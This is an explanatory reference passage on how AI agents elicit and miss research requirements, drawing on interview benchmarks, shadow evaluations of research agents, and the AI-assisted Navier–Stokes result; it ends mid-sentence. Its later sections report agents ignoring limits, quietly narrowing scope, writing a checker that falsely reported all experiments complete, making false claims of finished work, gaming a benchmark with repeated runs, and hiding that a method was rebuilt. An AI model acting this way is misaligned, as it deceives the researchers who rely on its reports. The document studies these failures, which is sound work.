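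Ferrari and colleagues call ambiguity a "conversational picklock" for this reason. By their count, clearing up the confusion revealed new knowledge in 91% of cases with the software engineers and 96% with the other experts. They judged the cases themselves while developing the theory, and they warn against treating the figures as a test of it. The method also fails when the analyst misunderstands something without noticing. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for "novelty in the movement". The analyst thought she meant changes of speed, and only learned much later that she meant changes of direction. Summarising what the customer said helps catch such mistakes.

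Sometimes the questions changed what the customer wanted. A physician asked for software that would reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists. Later he complained that general practitioners often prescribed antihistamines to patients who needed antibiotics. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. After about ten seconds, the physician decided that his main aim was to help general practitioners recognise when a condition could be severe.

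### Interviews with simulated customers

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a test for AI interviewers built from 101 descriptions of websites. For each site, annotators wrote a complete list of requirements and a short, vague request, such as one for a website to search stocks and generate reports. The hidden requirements were those on the list that were missing or vague in the request. There were 632, about six per site, divided fairly evenly among interaction (what users can do), content (what the site shows) and visual style.

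A language model plays the customer. It opens with the vague request and reveals a hidden requirement only when the interviewer asks a relevant question. If a question concerns anything other than a hidden requirement, it says it doesn't care. The interviewer can ask one question per turn for up to 20 turns, and can stop early. The interviewer's main score is the share of hidden requirements it uncovers, so finding two out of six scores 0.33.

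DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest of the seven models, at 0.32, and the others scored between 0.08 and 0.19. Three models stopped after fewer than six questions on average, which left them little chance of finding everything. But GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns and still scored only 0.13, which suggests it mostly asked about the wrong things. Letting the models reason in writing before each question made their interviews more efficient, but four of the seven uncovered less in total.

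DeepSeek V3.2 found 48% of the interaction requirements and 46% of the content requirements, but only 1% of the style requirements. Almost every other model found less than 1% of the style requirements. The simulated customers had their style preferences ready and could have given one in answer to a simple question about colours or layout, so in the terms of this reference, these requirements were omitted rather than tacit.

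The models also seldom asked about things the customer had already said. DeepSeek V3.2 asked 24 such clarifying questions and 275 that explored something new. Only 5% of the clarifying questions uncovered a hidden requirement. That seems to contradict Ferrari and colleagues, but the test could not have shown much benefit from clarifying, because the simulated customer can reveal only what is on its list. Someone like the bus passenger can answer a puzzled interviewer with a goal that nobody had listed.

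An interviewer needs depth as well as breadth. Aithal and colleagues tested whether models could follow one topic far enough, using 216 interviews with scripted replies. If the interviewer asked a generic question, the scripted user repeated an unhelpful answer. The models properly completed 99.1% of the interviews but reached the right final answer in only 81.0%. In the typical failure, the model accepted an intermediate answer and stopped. A researcher reading the transcript might not notice, because the interview looks finished.

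### Asking from a checklist

Much the same team then built OntoAgent and gave it a three-level checklist (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *From Chat to Interview*). The top level consists of interaction, content and style. The second level lists broad topics, such as search or login, and the third lists specific points to settle, such as how users can filter the search results. Human experts chose the three top headings, and a language model filled in the rest from other website descriptions.

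Before the interview, OntoAgent ranks the topics by how closely they fit the customer's request. After each reply, it reranks the remaining topics, picks one, and has the language model write a question about it. If the customer says the site doesn't need a login, for example, OntoAgent drops every question about logins. After several fruitless questions under one heading, it asks whether there is anything else to discuss there and moves on if there isn't.

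| Interviewer | All hidden requirements | Style requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Model asking freely | 0.13 | under 0.01 |
| Best of the improved prompts | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| OntoAgent | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The improved prompt in the second row, which warns the model about common interviewing mistakes, helped a lot overall but did little for style. Adding only the checklist to the free-asking model raised its overall score from 0.13 to 0.41, and ranking and dropping topics accounted for the rest of the gain. The choice of model made less difference. With six other models in place of GPT-5.1, OntoAgent scored between 0.55 and 0.68. Claude Opus 4.5, the weakest interviewer in the earlier study at 0.08, scored 0.63.

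So the models could ask a good question about style once prompted to raise the subject. Their weakness had been in choosing which topics to cover. This is encouraging, because a list of topics is much easier to supply than better judgment.

However, the checklist fit the test unusually well. Its three top headings are the benchmark's own categories of hidden requirements, and the rest came from the training half of the same collection of websites. That is reasonable for building websites, since future customers will also have preferences about things like colour. Research goals have no such collection yet, but a laboratory could start one from its old proposals and referee reports.

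A checklist can also be too narrow. Singhal and colleagues compared trained interviewers who wrote their own scripts with untrained human interviewers who had an AI-written script and a display that tracked which topics they had covered. The assisted group covered fewer topics (9.6 against 14.5) but asked roughly three times as many follow-up questions on each. The groups differed in training and recruitment, so the software may not explain the whole difference. The scripts were limited to the seven or eight topics that the interviewer knew best, which is risky if the aim is to find out what the interviewer doesn't know.

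These results depend on how closely simulated customers resemble real ones. Jin and colleagues replayed 33 human interviews with their simulated customer and found that it usually revealed a requirement when the real person had. But they also told the simulated customer which questions were relevant, making agreement easier. In OntoAgent's small test with people, six students played customers and rated its effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the best alternative.

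*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that simulation can be useful. Its simulated participants vary in how much they remember, how long they talk and how willing they are to share sensitive information. The team tested five AI interviewers on these participants and on 450 real people. Scores from the simulated and real interviews had an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures. Simulations may therefore be good enough for judging which interviewer is better.

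Even these participants answer from a fixed set of memories, six of which hold the findings the interviewer is supposed to draw out. None of them could revise the project's aim halfway through, as the physician did. A high score in such a test is good evidence that an interviewer can elicit omitted requirements, but almost no evidence that it can elicit emergent ones.

### Guessing what people left unsaid

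AI can also read an interview afterwards and infer what the person might want. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues tried this in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026), using transcripts of 12 interviews of about an hour each at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. Their system, LENS, first extracts people's explicit requests. It then uses the transcript and a list of the company's software tools to suggest "latent" requirements, which are useful things the software could do that nobody asked for. In one case, staff spent two hours a month per analyst listening to recorded calls, and LENS proposed transcribing and screening the calls automatically.

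At its best setting, the first step found every explicit request, but about six of the 22 requests it listed (27%) were wrong. In two-thirds of the errors, people mentioned doing something by hand and LENS listed this as a request for automation, although its instructions prohibited that. It also listed descriptions of existing automation as requests, and made errors when people sought confirmation with "right?". With so few errors, these proportions are rough.

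An AI interviewer could easily make the first kind of error with a scientist. A researcher who mentions reading model transcripts by hand may seem to want a tool to do it, but may get most of their ideas from that reading.

LENS produced 104 latent requirements, which two company experts rated. On average, they judged that 75% would save time, 14.5% would save none or take extra time, and the rest were uncertain. The experts agreed only moderately: one gave the top rating to 57% of the requirements and the other to 27%. They did not rate whether the person interviewed wanted each one. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend treating the requirements as ideas to bring to the next discussion. An agent should likewise put its guesses about a research goal to the researcher as questions before acting on them.

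People can often check such guesses quickly. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to write five requirements each for a programming editor, then had GPT-4o rewrite them. In 43% of cases, the person said the new version included something important they had not stated. Only 5% of the rewrites introduced an error. The participants knew which version the AI had written, which may have influenced them. Some may also have decided a detail was important only when they saw it, but that would still be useful, because it would mean a rewritten request can bring out emergent requirements as well as omitted ones.

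### A short interview about a research goal

The interview below applies these methods to the persona request. The questions and the judgments in the last column are original to this reference and untested.

| Question | Method | Could the researcher answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Which models may I use, and how much may I spend? | Checklist | Yes |
| Who will read the result, and what will they do with it? | Checklist | Yes |
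| Is there anything I must not use, change or send to anyone? | Checklist | Partly: only the limits that come to mind |
| Why do you want to know how models represent personas? | Laddering | Yes, for two or three steps |
| By "represent", do you mean a pattern that occurs with the persona, or one that produces it? | Ambiguity | Probably, after hearing both readings |
| Here are three published studies. Which two are alike in a way that matters to you, and how does the third differ? | Repertory grid | Partly: the choice is easy, but the reason may take some work |
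| How detailed should the final account be? | Checklist | Only a guess, until there is a draft |
| Which result would surprise you enough to change your plans? | Open question | Partly: other surprises will turn up |
| What would it take for a model to "have" a persona? | Open question | No, because the field has no settled view |

The whole interview might take 20 minutes, far less than the several days an agent could spend working from a misreading of the goal. The first five questions are probably worth asking before almost any long run. The sixth takes more preparation because the agent has to find studies that differ in interesting ways. If it chose three that all used classifiers, the researcher could never say that classifiers were the problem.

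The last three questions are riskier, because people rarely refuse a direct question about their own project, and the researcher will probably answer even without knowing the answer. For example, the researcher may make up on the spot that a model has a persona when its answers stay consistent over 50 prompts. That definition is precise enough to test, so the agent may spend a week on it. The agent should record how sure the researcher was of each answer, and return to the doubtful ones when it has results to show them.

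No checklist can include a topic that nobody has thought of. Ivey and colleagues measure this by counting the useful answers that fall outside the interviewer's guide, and an interviewer that only works through its list will get few of them. A checklist based on a laboratory's old proposals would include questions about budgets, models and readers, but probably not about how many features a person can keep in mind, because nobody had a reason to care about that until an agent could produce a catalogue of 4,000.

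## Two research questions whose authors rejected the answers

People who have spent months on a research question can judge someone else's answer to it in detail. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) used this to test research agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper's research team wrote down its main question, an agent spent six days producing its own paper about it, and the team reviewed that paper as they would a conference submission. The teams rejected both agent-written papers. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original team without seeing what the team found.

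The questions and the reviews are both public, so anyone can compare what the authors asked for with what they later complained about.

### What the authors asked for

The first question was related to the persona request from the earlier sections but more specific. Its authors, who included David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether personas can be broken down into traits, measured, and controlled by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They wanted a method for shifting behaviour through the weights, evidence on whether the traits are independent and can be combined, and at least one test of whether the traits affect a behaviour the agent hadn't trained for.

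The second question concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions about a table of data after reading some labelled examples from it. If the examples come from one hospital and the model is then used on patients from another who differ in some important way, its accuracy can drop without warning. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his co-authors wanted a detector that raises an alarm when a change in the data has made accuracy "materially worse", but ignores harmless changes. They also required the method to depend on a property specific to these models, so that it would work worse or not at all on ordinary ones.

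The authors deliberately gave no hints about promising approaches. The rest of the instructions were the same for both agents, which had to write a paper of at most nine pages, good enough for a top conference. They knew the reviewers would use the NeurIPS review form. They had to spend a minimum amount of time exploring ideas and get feedback from several AI reviewers. Each agent had $3,000 of credit for running the model, Claude Opus 4.8, and separate credit for experiments. It also had its own computer and web access.

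Kirgis and colleagues print the research questions with their background notes but only describe the general instructions. Going by both, the authors seem to have left out at least five things:

- how to choose the traits
- what kind of data would count as serious evidence
- how large a drop in accuracy is "materially worse"
- whether a negative result would be acceptable, and how much evidence it would need
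- what the authors wanted to do with a map of traits once they had one

The last omission mattered. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that he said he wouldn't put in a real review. Part of the point was to give developers a space of traits to search when training future personas. The background notes mention safety and the weaknesses of existing methods, but not this use. An interviewer who asked "why" a couple of times would probably have heard about it. But the authors had a reason not to mention it, since explaining the purpose might have given away their approach.

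### Why they rejected the papers

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The personas agent trained models to be more formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, and compared the resulting changes in the weights. Africa objected that these five traits looked hand-picked, and that the agent could have started from an established list such as the "big five" of personality psychology. To measure a trait, the agent mainly counted words from a list it associated with that trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the measure was "potentially circular". The agent also conceded in its main result that changing the weights worked no better than adjusting the model's internal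 activity as it runs, once both methods had the same capacity.

Africa did find one result interesting. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none beat methods that don't use the model's internals, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". In his experience those signals don't work either, so the agent was probably right about what it had tested and wrong to generalise. The agent offered a different detector that used only the model's predictions, but Nguyen recognised it as an existing method or part of one. The detector also did much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared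 with 0.76. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5.

The engineering went well. The agents repaired broken computing environments, used hundreds of GPU hours and produced complete, reproducible papers. Nine of the twelve collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but neither agent did.

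### Unstated, ignored or out of reach

An agent can fail to meet a requirement because nobody stated it, because the agent ignored it, or because the agent couldn't meet it. Better elicitation helps only if nobody stated the requirement. If the agent ignored it, the requirement has to be repeated or enforced, and if the agent couldn't meet it, rewording won't help. The sorting below is original to this reference.

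| What went wrong | What the agent knew | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked traits and mostly artificial changes in data | It should aim for a top conference | Never stated |
| A few failed attempts became a claim that nothing could work | It should design a detector | Never stated when a negative result is worth reporting |
| The main text ran onto a tenth page | The limit was nine pages | Ignored |
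| The personas agent settled on a method after 5 hours, having planned to explore for 42 | It should explore for a minimum time | Ignored |
| Neither agent started again after repeated bad reviews | It had the time, money and tools to do so | Lack of ability |

The first two rows are less clear-cut than they look, because the agents learned of these standards during the run. Each agent had its own reviewer, a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS form. The reviewers called the five traits "the friendliest possible case" for the method and pointed out that testing six hand-designed signals couldn't rule out all other signals. They never recommended acceptance.

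So within a few days both agents had many of the human experts' objections in writing, and they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The request left out the standards, which may explain why the agents started with weak data but not why they kept using it.

Part of the explanation is that the AI reviews didn't rank their objections. Those the experts considered fatal appeared beside many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Suppose an agent deals with 18 of a review's 20 comments. That looks like good progress, but if the other two concern the choice of traits and how to measure them, the paper is about as far from acceptance as before. A longer list of comments therefore helps an agent little if it can't prioritise them itself. Requirements engineers treat prioritisation as a separate job from elicitation for this reason, and often ask stakeholders to sort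 requirements into those the product must have, should have and could have. Africa could have sorted the 20 comments this way in a few minutes.

The agents also had trouble deciding which reviewer to believe. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports although the other reviewers were much harsher. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested the same tool on 200 human-written papers submitted to another conference. It favoured 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. The conference accepts about 32% of submissions, so if the tool likes a paper, the chance that the conference accepted it is

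(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) ≈ 0.41

A favourable review from this tool should therefore raise an author's estimate of the paper's chances from 32% to 41%, which is too small an increase to justify stopping work. The stricter reviewers may not be much more informative. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, both papers deserved rejection, so their results can't show whether a reviewer has good judgment or simply rejects everything.

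The ignored instructions are easier to diagnose. Both agents exceeded the abstract limit as well as the page limit, and only one used the paid review available to both. Kirgis and colleagues blame instruction drift. An agent that works for days produces more text than the model can process at once, so the harness must condense earlier material, and the agent may then follow its instructions less closely. In AM-Bench's five-minute tasks, by contrast, agents nearly always kept to the limits they were given.

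A program can enforce a page limit by counting pages and rejecting papers that are too long. Exploration is harder to enforce, because no program can easily tell whether an agent is seriously considering an alternative. The harness was supposed to stop the agents from writing for the first 48 hours, but a second copy of the model could waive the rule if it judged that the agent had explored enough. The personas agent had planned to compare three methods, but it dropped two after getting some encouraging results from the first. Removing the waiver would have prevented it from writing, but it could still have spent the remaining 43 hours on the same method.

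Neither agent managed to rethink its project after failing. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and didn't change direction again, although more than 100 hours remained. It could have handed the question to a copy of itself with no memory of the failed attempts. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to a lack of creative problem solving, while some of their co-authors think the agents were locked into their early beliefs.

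The instructions may have contributed too. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, so an agent without a working detector had an obvious reason to write about why detectors don't work. A useful addition would have been, "If you find nothing worth publishing, send me two pages on what you tried."

### The unreadable drafts

Both agents first submitted papers that the researchers found inscrutable, so the researchers asked for a more accessible version. This requirement was emergent, at least at first. Clarity was already a criterion on the NeurIPS form, but nobody had said what an unclear paper from an agent would look like, and people needed to see one before they could object to it. Earlier trial runs had also produced inscrutable papers, so the researchers could have described the problem before the main runs began.

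Even after the rewriting, the papers scored only 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. Africa found the prose so hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done. The main text contained no plots of results, while the original authors' paper had 15 figures. The agent's own reviewer complained of a 40-line block that "argues with hypothetical reviewers". This suggests that answering objections conflicted with writing clearly, though Kirgis and colleagues don't put it that way. Each round of review added objections, the agent answered them with caveats, and the caveats obscured the findings. Somebody needed to tell the agent that clarity mattered more than answering every objection.

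Prototyping is the usual method for finding emergent requirements. The team shows stakeholders a rough, cheap version and watches what they object to. A throwaway prototype, such as a few screens sketched on paper, is made only to get these reactions. An evolutionary prototype is a working version that the team keeps improving until it becomes the product. Throwaway prototypes are often better for early questions because nobody minds abandoning them, whereas a team that has spent weeks on a working version will be tempted to defend it.

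The agents' drafts were prototypes that arrived too late, because by the time the researchers asked for a clearer version, the experiments were over and only the wording could change. If the agent had written a single page after five hours, listing the five traits and some of the words used to measure them, Africa could have objected before it used most of its GPU time. The study couldn't allow that because it was testing how the agents did without help, but an ordinary researcher can ask for such a page.

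The trial runs served as prototypes for the instructions. The researchers saw agents commit to an approach too quickly in those runs, so they added the minimum exploration time, but the agents ignored it. The researchers also gave the logs of the trial runs to a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and asked it to improve the harness. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the agents had done in their research.

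### Writing a test for "publishable"

A fit criterion is a test that shows whether a product meets a requirement. The term comes from Volere, a method developed by the consultants Suzanne and James Robertson. For Jackson's requirement that the operator interface "must be easy to learn", the criterion could be that nine out of ten new operators issue a refund within ten minutes without help. Writing the test often exposes disagreements. One manager may have been thinking of new staff, and another of experienced staff who are switching from the old system.

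The agents had to produce a paper "worthy of publication". The natural criterion is that qualified reviewers give it at least 4 out of 6, a borderline accept on the NeurIPS form. But this test is not very stable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees independently judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The agents also can't apply this criterion while they work, so they have to rely on AI reviewers.

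Another approach is to break "publishable" into parts and write a criterion for each. The attempts below are original and untested.

| Requirement | Fit criterion | How a bad paper could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The traits have a principled basis | They come from a published list that the agent names before its first experiment | The list suits people but not language models |
| The measure isn't circular | Readers who don't know how a model was trained can pick the more cheerful of two answers 90% of the time | The difference is real but useless |
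| The data are realistic | The detector works on five public datasets whose changes nobody created for the experiment | All five are easy |
| Negative claims fit the evidence | Every "cannot" names the methods the agent tried | The claim is accurate and of no interest |
| The result matters | The author of the original paper names one thing they would now do differently | Hard to fool, but only the author can apply it |

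Applying the first four criteria would have caught several of the experts' main objections. An agent could check the first and fourth alone, and the third once somebody had defined "works". Meeting the criteria was necessary, but it wouldn't have made the papers publishable. In his review, Nguyen asked for more real datasets but admitted that adding them would not raise his score unless the paper also had a genuinely new detection method.

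The last criterion comes closest to what the authors wanted. The personas paper might have passed it, because Africa was interested in the result about style. It is a reasonable aim when one researcher delegates to an agent and doesn't care about conferences. But applying it takes the researcher's time, so an agent might be able to use it only two or three times in a project.

### Objections to the study

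Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues chose them to represent empirical work at the level of a top conference, and agents might do better on more routine questions. The core team is also known to think that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to happen soon, which could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. They disclose this view and released the reviews and survey responses so that others can check their interpretation.

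The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approach to the question. Africa's comment about missing the point of his team's paper suggests that this affected how he saw the work. But a circular measure is a problem regardless of who notices it, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections without seeing the original papers.

The harness might also have made the papers worse. The main runs used OpenClaw, which can run models from different companies. A bug forced the session to restart 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the personas run, and each restart lost some of the agent's context. The papers from the two runs were similarly poor despite the difference in restarts.

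To test the explanation further, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. They used the "ultra" setting, in which several copies of the model work together. The agent reread a file of instructions on every turn, and a program restarted it with a fresh review if it stopped early. Its dataset was an improvement because it contained real changes, but the agent again ran experiments too small to settle the question, contributed nothing new and ended with a negative result. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused and only a few hundred dollars for the writing. Neither model was good at planning its budget, since Opus 4.8 had spent too little and GPT-5.6 Sol spent too much too early.

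A single repeat makes the harness a less likely explanation but can't rule it out. It also weakens the idea that forgotten instructions were the main problem, because this agent could see them throughout.

More capable models have come out since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November assessment by the evaluator METR, concludes that the skills involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure. The two rejections are therefore a poor guide to what the newest agents can do.

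### When the requirements are stated

If unstated standards were the main problem, agents should do much better when somebody states them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, each proposed at least one unpublished follow-up to their own papers, 15 in total. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output becomes useless. The scientists also described what a successful paper would have to show.

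An AI model turned the answers into a detailed task description and two lists of grading questions. One list covered honesty, for example whether each number in the paper matched the experiment records. The other covered the required files and the scientist's conditions for success. The scientists then corrected these drafts, making 112 edits, or about seven per problem. The drafts served as throwaway prototypes, and the grading questions were in effect fit criteria. The task description the agents received included all the conditions for success, along with what they had to keep fixed and what they could change. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched any that stopped early, up to five times.

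Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed the honesty check, and 83 missed scientific targets the scientist had specified. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers and meeting 83.6% of the individual conditions on the other list.

The zero reflects a strict standard, since a paper fails if it misses a single condition. If a list had 20 conditions and a paper had an independent 83.6% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all only about 2.8% of the time (0.836²⁰). When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions, 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, which may have inflated its lead over the other agents.

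The failures resemble those in the shadow evaluations. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that agents had checked their work too leniently in 58, had noticed a shortfall but not gone back to fix it in 34, and had reduced the scope of the task without saying so in 21. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for finished experiments against this schedule rather than the original plan, so the program reported that 41 out of 41 were complete even though four planned experiments had never been scheduled.

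The honesty results are harder to reconcile with the earlier study. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by Opus 4.8, but in Lee and colleagues' test all 15 of its papers failed the honesty check, and 9 contained false claims of completed work. Different definitions explain some of the difference, since Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deliberate deception and Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between a paper and its code. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent was also told to double-check its helpers' work, which seems to have helped, since it caught five invented or misreported results before they reached the final draft.

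Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test with an even clearer goal. Epoch AI, a research group, asked agents to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one on set measures. For comparison, it used SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, had no internet access, and could each use 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for how much its method slowed training and excluding gains outside the task. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

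A precise target let both agents raise their scores without improving the method, by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. In the terms of the first section, the requirement was a better training method, the specification was a higher score, and the domain assumption was that only a better method would raise the score. The agents made that assumption false. The logs show that both knew the repeats would inflate their results, so they hadn't misunderstood what Epoch wanted. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

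Newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after several bad results. These agents had a clear goal and probably knew a method that would reach it, so more elicitation would have helped them little.

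## The Navier–Stokes problem: a careful statement that missed part of the question

The agents in the previous section often fell short of their instructions. In September 2026, agents at OpenAI did what their instructions required on the Navier–Stokes problem, but many mathematicians still thought the real question was open. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. An expert wrote the official statement with great care, but it accepted two kinds of answer, and one of them could leave open what most researchers in the field wanted to know.

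### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations date from the nineteenth century and describe how fluids such as water move. People use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time. The equation applies Newton's law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a small piece of fluid. The left side is the piece's acceleration as it moves. The right side adds up the forces on it: friction with the surrounding fluid (ν is the viscosity), differences in the pressure p, and any outside force f, such as the push of a propeller. A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, means that each piece of fluid keeps its volume.

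A flow is smooth if its velocity has no jumps or sharp corners, and neither do the velocity's rates of change, their rates of change, and so on. Mathematicians want to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere within a finite time, which they call breakdown or blowup. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so at that point the equations would no longer describe the fluid. Freiberger (2026) writes in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that aeroplanes would still fly, because practical uses of the equations don't involve such cases.

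The official statement dates from 2000, and the institute now publishes it as Fefferman (2022), *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*. Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, asked for a proof of any one of four statements:

| | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Endless space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth |
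| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | Same as A |
| C | Endless space | Any smooth force the solver chooses | For some smooth start and some such force, no flow stays smooth forever |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force the solver chooses | Same as C |

Fefferman offered this choice to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". He also added conditions to rule out uninteresting answers. In A and C, for instance, the starting velocity must fall off quickly at great distances, and a flow counts only if its total energy stays below some limit.

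### Two answers that are not opposites

A and C aren't opposites, because both could be true. Perhaps every fluid left alone stays smooth, while some fluid breaks down under a carefully designed force. One mathematician could then have proved A and another C, and both would have deserved the prize. The opposite of A is that some smooth flow breaks down with no outside force. If that is true, C must be true as well, since a force of zero is smooth. But C is easier to prove, because the solver can choose a force as well as a starting flow.

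The gap is easy to see with Zave and Jackson's condition from the first section, K, S ⊢ R. Applying the condition to this problem is original to this reference.

- R, the requirement: mathematicians find out whether a fluid can break down by itself.
- S, the specification: a proof of C.
- K, the domain assumption: if a fluid can break down under a smooth outside force, it can also break down without one.

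The gap affected only one of the two possible answers. A proof of C settles R only if K is true, whereas a proof of A would have settled R without any assumption.

Most experts seem to have accepted K without much thought. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, they usually leave f out of the equation because they assume a blowup would be the same with or without it. The assumption also mattered less while they expected fluids to stay smooth. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years ago nobody believed in a Navier–Stokes blowup.

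But K had no proof, and this was publicly documented in 2011. K is equivalent to the claim that if all unforced fluids stay smooth, all forced ones do too. In *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier-Stokes global regularity problem* (2011), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he knew of only one result of this kind, and it depended on an oversight in the official statement. For the repeating fluid in D, Fefferman had required the velocity and the force to repeat, but not the pressure. A pressure that keeps rising from one copy of the pattern to the next can push the whole fluid along, and Tao used this freedom to remove the effect of the force. Under the original wording, therefore, D could be true only if a repeating fluid could break down without a force, and a proof of D would have satisfied R.

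An erratum to the official statement now requires the pressure to be periodic as well. This correction was sensible, but it also removed the only proved link between the forced and unforced questions.

### Breaking the fluid with a force

While most groups left the force out, Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa built their method around it. They start with a well-behaved flow and add finer and finer ripples, one layer at a time. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, writes each step as

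N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi

N(u) is the force that a flow u needs in order to satisfy the equation. The flow and force so far are u_lo and f_lo, while u_hi is the new layer of ripples and f_hi is the extra force it needs. The aim is to make u_hi fairly large and f_hi tiny, and then repeat the step forever. A tiny force can be enough because the existing flow makes the new ripples grow exponentially, as Tao (2026) explained in a post on Mathstodon.

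An example with invented numbers shows why the force is hard to keep smooth. Suppose the ripples in layer k are 2^k times finer than the original flow, and each layer adds 1 to the top speed, so the top speed grows without limit. Finer ripples change more sharply, so each derivative of the force multiplies layer k's contribution by about 2^k. If layer k adds a force of size 2^(−3k), the contributions to the force and its first two derivatives have finite sums. But every layer contributes about 1 to the third derivative, so that sum is infinite and the force is not smooth. If layer k instead adds a force of size 2^(−k²), the sum is finite for every derivative and the force is smooth.

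By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a blowup with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. On 7 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced one with a smooth force, found with a great deal of help from AI. OpenAI announced its result for the full Navier–Stokes equations the next day, and the two sides disagree about the credit. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

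According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and it assigned agents running an unreleased model to all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, it suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. It also tried easier problems, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that a frictionless fluid can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this proof. After the groups had tried different approaches for a while, staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas and share them between groups.

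The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An OpenAI mathematician told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

None of the four official statements requires a breakdown without a force. A group given statement C could have set the force to zero, but it had no reason to make the problem harder.

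The agents proved C, and D followed from the same construction. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner and faster. The force comes last. The proof first describes the flow and then defines f as whatever is needed to balance the equation:

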